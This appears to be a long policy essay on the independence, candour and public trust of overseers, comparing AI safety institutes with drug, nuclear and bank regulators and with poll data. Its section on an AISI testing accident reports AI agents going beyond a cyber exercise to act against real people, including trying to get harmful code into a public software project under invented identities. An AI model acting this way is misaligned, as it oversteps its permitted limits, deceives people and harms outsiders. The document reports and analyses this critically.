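This argument is persuasive about who should set acceptable risk, and the British MPs who examined AISI's work also wanted elected politicians to do that. It is a much weaker argument for political control of findings. Voters can't blame a president for ignoring a warning they never saw, and a president who manages the testers can hide it from them. Independent findings therefore help voters hold politicians to account. Sotomayor also points out that elected Congresses and presidents created independent agencies, so voters had some say in that too.

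Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with Roberts but worried about the result. He noted that the agencies still write rules and judge disputes, and that a president who directs all of them could use one after another against a disfavoured business. "Electoral accountability is a good thing", he wrote, but "it cannot be the only thing". He would return the powers to write rules and judge disputes to Congress and the courts.

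Testers make choices of their own, such as which dangers to look for and which weaknesses to call serious. They should have to answer for those choices, and there are several ways to arrange this without letting a minister edit the results.

Inspectors general can investigate an agency from within, as the NRC's did after Davis-Besse. But a president can remove them too. Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law requiring notice to Congress, but she didn't reinstate them.

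Legislative committees can demand explanations in public. Kaptur and Murray wrote to the NRC asking for the reasons behind every rule change, every formal dissent by its staff and every letter from its advisory committee, all within 15 days. But both were senior members of the minority party, so they could not compel the agency to answer. Congress can also build checks into an agency's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority for decisions, so that a commission would need at least one vote from the minority party. That would protect dissenters better than a letter, though it might leave the commission unable to decide anything.

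Courts can overturn a decision that lacks good reasons. In 2013 a federal judge struck down the age limit that Sebelius had imposed on the contraceptive, finding it politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. By then the limit had been in force for more than a year, which is longer than most AI models stay current. A court also needs a legal decision to review, and an advisory report from AISI or CAISI usually isn't one.

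Publishing the reasons for decisions works faster. The NRC has to propose a rule, take comments and explain its final choice, and it received 136 submissions on the rule about evidence from government reactors. It also lets staff formally record disagreements with their managers. AISI could easily copy both practices by publishing its reasons for changing its testing programme, with any dissent attached.

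Outside peer review is the best check on the science, because reviewers can see mistakes that a judge or an MP would miss, but it also needs protecting. The 2025 order directed the NRC to shrink its advisory committee, and a bill before Congress in July 2026 would have limited the committee's reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). For AI, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of university and non-profit laboratories with their own computing power and stable funding. If several of them repeated a government institute's tests, a minister who wanted to suppress a result would have to persuade all of them to withhold it.

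The Slaughter ruling may also leave Congress a way to protect an American AI institute from presidential control. Roberts left open how far the president's control extends to bodies that only investigate and inform, and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. One existing example is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. CAISI's lack of enforcement powers, otherwise a weakness, could make it easier for Congress to set up a similar institute of its own to test models and publish the results without reporting to the White House.

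## Candour about findings and errors

Even when the law lets an institute publish without a minister's approval, the institute still decides what to say. For an overseer, candour means telling the public what it found, how sure it is, and what it got wrong. An overseer can lack candour without saying anything false, for instance by announcing that a model passed but omitting that the testers had access to it for only three days.

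Candour differs from transparency, which only requires releasing documents. O'Neill pointed out in her 2002 Reith Lectures that openness ends secrecy but not necessarily deception. In her view, people need information they can use to judge a claim. *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), a Royal Society report she helped write, says that readers should be able to find information, understand it, assess how far to rely on it, and use it. Ten thousand pages of test logs on a website would meet only the first requirement for most people.

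### The American bank stress test of 2009

Early in 2009 investors couldn't tell which large American banks were close to failure, so they were wary of all of them. In February the Federal Reserve and other supervisors began to test the 19 largest. They imagined a recession in which the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The banks estimated their own losses in that recession, and more than 150 supervisors, economists and other specialists compared the estimates across banks and changed those they found too optimistic. A bank passed if its capital (its own money, which absorbs losses) would stay above a fixed minimum until the end of 2010.

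The supervisors published their method in April and the results two weeks later. They estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion, and named ten that needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. They also showed the losses they expected at each bank on each main type of loan or investment. The ten banks had until November to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to provide it if investors wouldn't. Nine of them needed no new public money.

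The test had faults. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the 8.9% that supervisors had assumed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed had reduced several shortfalls after banks objected, including Citigroup's, from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later called the test a turning point in the crisis because it gave investors "credible information about prospective losses at banks". He was praising his own agency's work, but investors did invest in banks that had just failed a public test.

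### The European test that Dexia passed

On 15 July 2011 the European Banking Authority, a new agency that coordinated national supervisors, published stress test results for 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of only €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, passed with a main capital ratio of 10.4% in the test's imagined recession, against a pass mark of 5%. That October, other lenders stopped funding it. Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments offered to guarantee up to €90 billion of Dexia's borrowing.

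The 10.4% may have been calculated correctly, but the test left out the two dangers that mattered most to Dexia. It didn't include a default by any euro-area government, although Greek bonds were already trading far below face value. It also measured capital rather than access to cash, and Dexia financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing that it had to keep renewing.

| | United States, May 2009 | Europe, July 2011 |
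|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 8 |
| Combined shortfall | $75 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Published for each bank | Expected losses by type of loan or investment | About 3,000 figures, including government bonds by country |
| Money behind the test | The US Treasury | Each national government separately |
| What followed | Most of the ten raised the capital privately | Dexia needed a rescue within three months |

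The Europeans released more data than the Americans. Analysts could use it to rerun the test with bigger losses on government bonds, as two OECD economists, Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Patrick Slovik, had done after a similar test in 2010. They found that banks held 83% of these bonds in a part of their accounts where the 2010 test assumed no losses. The European tests were therefore useful to bank analysts, but a depositor who read only that Dexia had passed would have been misled.

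The difference in funding probably matters more than the difference in disclosure. The American supervisors could risk finding a large shortfall because the Treasury stood ready to fill it. In Europe each government had to support its own banks, and some were already struggling to borrow. A test that assumed a Greek default might have frightened investors without offering any remedy. In December the same authority set a stricter capital target, valued government bonds at market prices and found a shortfall of about €115 billion. The July result could have come about without anyone lying, because officials who dread a bad result can choose a mild test.

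### What a published pass should include

A pass is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what the testers assumed, what they left out, how many products failed, and what the consequences of failing would have been.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since succeeding at a task proves that the model can do it. They can't establish an upper bound, because a failure may only reflect the testers' methods. Even a precise score supports predictions only about similar tasks under similar conditions. For example, solving 60% of a set of hacking exercises doesn't show that a model would get into 60% of company networks.

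A candid report would say that the testers "did not find" a dangerous ability, how hard they looked, whether the developer had removed the model's refusals, and which dangers nobody tested for. An institute could fit this on one page before the technical results.

AI institutes face a problem like Europe's missing money. If AISI concluded that a model already used by millions of people was too dangerous, it would have to announce a problem that nobody in Britain had the authority to solve. There is no evidence that this has made AISI's tests milder, but it is a reason for AISI to give readers the test conditions as well as the verdict.

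### Aduhelm

An overseer can also explain a decision at length and still leave people doubting the explanation. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company had stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested neither would succeed. After Biogen added later data, one trial showed that patients on a high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

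The FDA took this evidence to a panel of outside advisers in November 2020 and asked whether, given everything else, the successful trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven advisers said no, and the other was uncertain.

Seven months later the agency approved the drug on different grounds. Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA judged that clearing it was "reasonably likely" to help patients. American law allows accelerated approval on such evidence if the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. But an FDA official had told the advisers that the agency wasn't using amyloid in this way, so they never voted on the argument behind the approval. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision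 in recent U.S. history".

The FDA argued in its defence that advisers' votes don't bind it, that it had openly acknowledged uncertainty about the benefit, and that people with a fatal disease needed earlier access to a promising drug. Within weeks it also published internal memos in which its staff disagreed. This was very transparent by the standards of most regulators.

The FDA's acting head, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. Two House committees ran their own inquiry, and their staff reported in December 2022 that the approval was "rife with irregularities". The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that the agency hadn't properly recorded many of them. FDA staff had also written the advisers' briefing document jointly with the company, although it included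 a dissent from the agency's statistician. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route in about three weeks. The agency replied that the decision was based on the science and that its own review had found the contacts with Biogen appropriate. In January 2025 the inspector general reported on 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including this one.

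Medicare, which insures most older Americans, refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial. The reasoning about amyloid now looks better, because another drug that clears the protein, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023.

The FDA may have been partly right about the biology, but it should have put its real argument to the advisers before deciding. A second meeting would have delayed the decision by a few months. AI institutes could easily make the same mistake, because they have few fixed thresholds. If testers decide after seeing a result that a different measure matters more, they should publish the original measure too, and ask outsiders about the change before announcing a conclusion.

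### When secrecy is reasonable

Bank supervisors usually justify keeping ratings confidential by saying that disclosure could cause a run. Disclosure does not always have that effect. In 2009 they named ten weak banks and no run followed, but the Treasury had promised to support those banks. Confidentiality is easier to defend when there is no such promise.

AI testers have two good reasons to withhold details. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological task would help somebody to attempt it, and publishing the test questions would spoil them for later models. Neither reason justifies hiding which model they tested, how long they had to test it, how confident they are in their findings or whether the developer fixed the problem. Attackers would gain little from knowing these things.

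An overseer can still let outsiders check secret work, most simply by publishing it later. Michael Barr released Silicon Valley Bank's confidential ratings seven weeks after the bank failed, when they could no longer cause a run. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI institute could set a similar deadline for each weakness it reports, with exceptions for dangers that nobody can fix.

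Readers may suspect that officials edited a report between its completion and its release. To rule this out, the institute could publish a cryptographic hash of the report on the day it finishes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing a single word produces a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of a long report, but anyone can later use it to confirm that the released text is the original.

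Some material can never be published, so someone with a security clearance has to read it on the public's behalf. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does this for Britain's intelligence agencies. The prime minister can remove passages from its reports, but asterisks mark the deletions, so the public at least knows where something is missing. Cleared readers need their own technical staff to judge whether the institute's findings are sound.

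### What CAISSI still publishes

The American institute's silence covers less than critics sometimes suggest. In June 2026 newspapers reported that the government had told the centre, then still called CAISI, to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November ABC News carried a report that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

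That is too broad. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and guidance from October and November. But the list shows no evaluation devoted to an American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. The centre does run such evaluations. By May it had completed more than 40, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). At the start of December, the halt still appeared to hold for American models, about which the public had never learned much.

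The government has said little about why. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre for the November report. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June whose headline linked the new limits to growing concerns about national security. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an order letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers.

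National security is a plausible reason for withholding some results, at least until someone fixes the weakness. But the GLM-5.2 assessment shows how much an institute can disclose without giving instructions for misuse. It reports that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks, and that they block fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. It includes error bars, calls GLM-5.2 only "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and warns that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. CAISSI could publish a similar report about an American model once it was on sale.

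CAISI may also publish reports only on Chinese models because it relies on American developers' cooperation. It needs no permission to test an open-weight Chinese model, but American developers could stop giving it access to unreleased models if a report embarrassed them. Whatever the reason, people who see reports only on Chinese models will tend to think American ones are safer, even if every report is accurate. NIST still lists unclassified evaluations among the centre's duties, so at least some of the unpublished results are presumably not classified. CAISI could start by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with the date of each test and the reason for withholding the results.

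CAISSI expects more openness from companies. In October it issued guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on what to do when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions in training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, which end with notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

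### The unpublished testing framework

Trump's June order also called for a voluntary government testing framework covering models' hacking abilities. A White House official said it was finished by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but as of 10 September the White House still hadn't released it (CBS News, 2026).

It is unclear whether the administration has released the framework since then. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still objecting that the order did not publicly define a "covered frontier model". The definition determines which models participating developers are asked to give the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", their first outside customers. These partners are mainly companies that run critical infrastructure, and the order set no public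 criteria for choosing them.

The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting America's technological advantages from foreign adversaries among the order's aims, which is the nearest thing to an official reason for the secrecy. That aim could justify hiding the test tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, since a developer or a foreign government could use them to prepare. It doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know how long a review lasts, who can become a trusted partner or what happens if a developer disputes the result. The supervisors who ran the 2009 stress test published their method before the results, which made it harder to accuse them of adjusting the rules to suit particular banks.

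### AISI's accident

AISI has been much more open, including about its own worst mistake. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published about a week later, explains that agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet while trying to solve an exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

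The report admits several errors:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with older models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran.
- It had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits.
- It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

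AISI is also careful about what it concludes from the incident. It notes that there were few events, that the testers had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and that it couldn't say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. A 35-page technical report gives specialists more detail to check. Three weeks after its October account of the security changes, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

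The report is less candid where it defends the institute. It describes the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and says it occurred in a "controlled evaluation". But AISI is supposed to uncover such behaviour before it reaches the public, and a test in which agents can bother strangers for three days isn't well controlled. Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said more bluntly that detecting an incident after the fact "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

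Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since it doesn't sell the models and most of the report's lessons concern its own mistakes.

Disclosing the accident is evidence that AISI is candid, but the accident itself is evidence that AISI is careless, so whether the disclosure should raise or lower trust depends on what people trust AISI to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful overseer has a serious accident in 10% of years and a careless one in 40%. Suppose also that a candid overseer discloses 90% of its accidents and a secretive one 20%, and that careful overseers are no more likely than careless ones to be candid. Someone who starts with even odds that an overseer is careful, and even odds that it is candid, should reason as follows.

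| What people learn | Chance that the overseer is candid | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| It discloses a serious accident | 82% | 20% |
| A year passes with no disclosure | 45% | 55% |

So people should have more confidence in what such an overseer reports and less in its ability to run dangerous tests safely. A year in which it reports no problems is little evidence about either.

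AISI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than the table suggests, because AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The agents had acted in public, and AISI had to warn the software platform and the people the agents had contacted. If a secretive overseer would also have disclosed 60% of accidents like this one, the disclosure raises the chance that AISI is candid only to 60%. AISI's admission that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly is better evidence, because probably only AISI knew this, whereas outsiders could see the fake identities. AISI also disclosed the incident fairly quickly. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, company officials learned of it weeks before the public did and "kept it under wraps", according to Reuters, as quoted by Irwin (2026) in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

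The damage to AISI's reputation for care is harder to repair, because so far the public mostly has AISI's own account of the improvements. In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was checking its past tests for similar behaviour. Publishing the full results of both would help. METR knows the work well, but AISI says the settings it used were common practice among evaluators, so METR may be inclined to excuse habits it shares. It would also be useful to include a security specialist from outside the field in the review.

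Ministers also have to avoid punishing disclosure, or the next institute with an accident will say as little as it can. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a workable compromise. It normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days. Pilots whom the agency has found in violation during the previous five years don't qualify. AISI deserves similar leniency for the July accident, but not for a second accident with the same cause.

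## Why public trust rises and falls

AISI's account of its July accident gave people some reason to trust its reports more, but also to doubt how careful it is. Hardly anyone can have changed their opinion in this way, because most people have probably never heard of AISI. Public trust, as measured by polls, can change for reasons that have little to do with how well an overseer works. Polls about drug and nuclear regulators, which are much better known than the AI institutes, show that trust can be only loosely related to trustworthiness.

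### What a trust question measures

Pollsters usually ask how much confidence people have in an agency, from a great deal to none, but the result depends on what people are asked to trust the agency with. In August 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that about 60% of adults were confident that the FDA gives the public trustworthy information about public health. On a narrower question, KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) reports that 56% had little or no confidence in American health agencies to make recommendations about childhood vaccine schedules. These results are compatible, since someone may believe the FDA about contaminated lettuce but not about vaccines.

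Polls also don't measure what people do. Baier's customers kept buying food from a shop they no longer trusted, and someone who tells a pollster they distrust the FDA may take an FDA-approved pill that evening. People will also answer questions about bodies they have never thought about, and a poll rarely shows which answers those are.

Many polls on AI measure support for rules rather than trust in whoever enforces them. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. So a large majority for regulation doesn't show whether people trust the present overseers.

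The trade-offs a question mentions can also change people's answers. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better. Respondents split almost evenly when the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown.

### Whom people would trust to oversee AI

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at six out of ten or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. RAND then asked who they would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as AI becomes more capable. They could choose only one answer, and the options included the US government, private firms,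 a foreign government and two kinds of partnership.

The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and his co-authors treat this as having no opinion, but it could also mean people distrusted every option, and the survey can't separate the two. Among people who chose an institution, more than half wanted a multinational or public-private partnership. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, not who should check it. Someone might want a partnership to operate a system and a government agency to inspect it.

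Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults in the United States and 28,333 in 24 other countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had at least some trust (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The figure was 89% in India and 22% in Greece. At the time, Greece was subject to the EU AI Act and India had no law specifically on AI, so the answers can't have had much to do with the quality of regulation. They probably reflect what people think of their governments in general.

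In one survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI and 47% did not. Two months after President Trump took office, 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. According to dev.ua's summary, the Stanford AI Index for 2026 reports that 31% of Americans trust the government to regulate AI responsibly. The 13-point difference between 44% and 31% could come from the wording, the sample or the date.

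Fox News found in early 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in 2023. A new president took office in that time, so Democrats and Republicans may have moved in opposite directions while the total stayed steady.

Neither party has much credibility on AI. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, while the White House was asking developers to keep new models from AISI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. On the same issue, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

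The Fathom poll suggests that Americans trust independent experts and non-profits more than they trust government and industry. Fathom promotes a plan for private organisations to verify AI systems, so it has an interest in this result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, commissioned a nationally representative poll in Britain in late 2025. TechRound reports that 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. Imogen Parker of the institute used its research to argue that AI should have to be "safe before sale" (Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*).

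The 89% probably overstates how firmly people hold this view, because it is easy to agree that a regulator should exist. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in which a much smaller majority, 58%, named an independent regulator among the bodies that should ensure AI is used safely.

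A few British polls mention AISI by name. In December 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, and 78% wanted the AI Security Institute, "or similar", to have real powers to make AI safe. In *2025 Poll Results* (2025) from ControlAI, which campaigns for such powers, 74% supported turning the institute into a regulator. People could support either proposal without having heard of AISI or knowing that it lacks these powers. Neither question measures whether people believe what AISI reports, which is the kind of trust it most needs.

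### The FDA and party loyalty

Annenberg's surveys repeat the same question about the FDA, so their results can be compared over time. The Washington Times (2025) reported the first two figures below, *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reported the third, and Medical Economics (2026) reported the last.

| Survey | Confident that the FDA gives trustworthy information |
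|---|---|
| September 2024 | 73% |
| August 2025 | 63% |
| February 2026 | 60–62% (range for three health agencies, including the FDA) |
| August 2026 | 59–61% (same range) |

Health agencies lost public confidence in 2025 (Rozansky, 2026, *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*). Americans weren't simply losing faith in medicine, since 87% were still confident in their own doctor or nurse, about the same as in 2024. The agencies lost little more confidence in 2026, although the FDA's commissioner resigned and its vaccine chief left that year. Trust evidently didn't fall by a fixed amount each time something went wrong at the FDA.

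The losses were mainly among Democrats. KFF found that the share of Democrats who trusted the FDA for vaccine information had fallen by 19 points since 2023, while the Republican share had risen by 10. The division over the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is even wider. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. Nationally, it fell from 77% to 50%.

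Party loyalty probably explains part of the change, since Republicans began to trust these agencies a little more once a Republican president had chosen their leaders. But Democrats also had good reasons to trust the FDA less, because it had lost thousands of staff and its leaders had at times overruled its scientists. Some Republicans could also reasonably approve of the new leaders if they believed the old ones had been too close to drug companies. Even so, Democrats' trust in the CDC fell 58 points while Republicans' rose four, and these changes can't both be accurate judgments of whether its advice is sound.

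People seem to distinguish between an agency and the politicians in charge of it. In Annenberg's survey of 1,650 adults in February 2026, 67% were confident in the health agencies' career scientists, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. An AI institute may therefore keep the trust of some readers who distrust the minister if its reports name the scientists responsible and the minister cannot edit them.

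Not every change in trust follows party lines as closely. Lotz (2026), in *Americans' trust in the food safety net is spoiling*, reports that confidence in the federal government to keep food safe reached a record low in a 2026 Gallup poll, after several simultaneous outbreaks of illness. Contaminated food can make anyone ill, and people don't need expertise to notice when it does. A dangerous AI model might lower trust in a similar way if it caused visible harm, but the public would learn of the danger only after the overseer had failed.

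### Japanese opinion before and after 2011

Japan shows how late public opinion can shift. In a 2009 government survey, about 60% of Japanese adults wanted more nuclear power. Supporting nuclear power is not the same as trusting its regulator, but few people would have wanted more reactors if they believed nobody competent was inspecting them.

In *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures Before and After the Fukushima Accident* (2013), Wouter Poortinga, Midori Aoyagi and Nick Pidgeon compared surveys from Britain and Japan taken before and after the accident. They concluded that the Japanese public appeared to have completely lost trust in nuclear safety and regulation, while British attitudes to nuclear power hardly changed.

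Japan's nuclear regulator was as weak just before the 2011 tsunami as it was just after. Its weaknesses dated back many years, and some were public knowledge. In 2002, newspapers reported that TEPCO had falsified inspection records and that the regulator had mistreated the whistleblower. So the Japanese public was right to distrust the regulator in 2011, but it already had good reasons to do so in 2002.

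### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and asked how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a year without incidents. The only positive item with a large effect described a board, including local citizens and environmentalists, that had legal authority to shut the plant down. Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a similar arrangement for preventing capture.

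Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Accidents and lies are specific events that make the news, whereas safe operation produces little to report. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Distrust then lasts, partly because people who distrust an organisation avoid it and so never see evidence that might change their minds.

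One weakness of the experiment is that the good and bad events weren't equally important. People learn more about a plant from a cover-up than from a quiet year, so the students may have been reasoning well. In the earlier invented example, a careful overseer has accidents in 10% of years and a careless one in 40%. A single accident cuts the chance that the overseer is careful from 50% to 20%. Three years without an accident raise it to 27%, 36% and then 46%, and it passes 50% only after a fourth.

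Recovery takes far longer when accidents are rare. If the figures were 1% and 4% a year, one accident would have the same effect on a reasonable person, but undoing it would take about 45 years without an accident. A slow recovery after a nuclear accident therefore doesn't show that people are irrational. But an overseer can't rely on a clean record to restore trust quickly, and needs to give people other evidence that it has improved.

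Later studies have qualified Slovic's claim. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with firm opinions mostly interpreted events to fit their existing views, and the asymmetry was clearest among those in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was weaker for general policies than for particular events.

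These results fit the American polls. Committed Republicans and Democrats can read the same news about the FDA and draw opposite conclusions, so people without a firm view are the most likely to react to an overseer's record. Most of the public probably still has no firm view on AI institutes.

### Whether explanations help

*Can Decision Transparency Increase Citizen Trust in Regulatory Agencies?* (2021) found that regulators could raise public trust by explaining their decisions, but only to a limited extent. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues showed some people in a representative sample of Dutch citizens more about how a regulator had reached its decision, then compared their trust with that of people who had seen less. A later experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen, Femke de Vries and Robin Bouwman tested whether openness by regulators also makes people trust the industries they regulate.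 Its title describes the effect as "contingent and modest".

In a Swedish experiment published in 2014, Jenny de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when a decision involved trading human life or well-being against something else. Decisions about releasing a dangerous AI model involve this kind of trade-off.

Experiments like these measure trust minutes after someone has read a short text, usually one that presents a reasonable decision. They can't show whether people would still trust the regulator a year later. An increase in trust also doesn't show that the explanation helped people judge better, since a fluent defence of a bad decision might raise trust just as much. A more informative experiment would give some participants a sound decision and others a poor one, with the reasons for each, and check whether trust rose in the first group and fell in the second. When the FDA published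 its staff's objections to approving Aduhelm, it gave people grounds to trust that decision less, which would count as a failure if success meant only an increase in trust.

### A game of users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of trust in AI regulation with three groups of players. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules strictly. Players tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better, so successful strategies spread even if no player reasons about what the others will do.

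*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, uses the same payoffs and assigns them numbers. Each group gains 4 when users adopt safe AI. Making AI safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and strict enforcement reduces the regulator's by 0.5. A strict regulator that finds unsafe AI fines the developer 1.5, which reduces the regulator's own payoff by another 0.5. In the riskier version of the game, unsafe AI leaves users slightly worse off than having no AI, at −0.4. Each cell below gives the payoffs to the user, the developer and the regulator, in that order.

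| AI and regulator | Users always trust | Users trust only strict regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI, strict regulator | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe AI, lenient regulator | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Unsafe AI, strict regulator | −0.4, 2.5, 3 | −0.4, 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe AI, lenient regulator | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users always trust, regulation decays in three steps:

1. A lenient regulator earns 4 whatever developers do, and a strict one earns 3.5 or 3, so leniency spreads.
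2. With lenient regulators, a developer earns 4 from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI, so unsafe AI spreads.
3. Users now lose 0.4 each time, and do better by giving up AI altogether. If unsafe AI were still of some use to them, they would carry on using it and nothing would improve.

The outcome changes if users check the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only when the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then earns nothing, because nobody uses the AI, so strictness spreads. Developers facing strict regulators earn 3.5 from safe AI and 2.5 from unsafe AI, so they make it safe, and users get the full 4. Strictness spreads only while enforcement costs regulators less than they gain from adoption. If it cost 5, a strict regulator would lose 1 and do better by being lenient, even if users checked its reputation.

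Alalawi and colleagues also tried having governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. With the numbers above, a reward of more than 1 makes it worthwhile for regulators to be strict when AI is unsafe. But once developers behave, regulators have nobody to catch, so they lose the reward and have a reason to relax. The reward produced some trust and some safe AI when the AI wasn't too risky for users.

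In the model, when developers are safe, being strict lowers a regulator's payoff by 0.5 whether users never trust anyone or always trust. People who distrust an overseer whatever it does therefore give it as little reason to be careful as people who trust it whatever it does. Much the same is true of voters who judge a regulator only by which party runs it.

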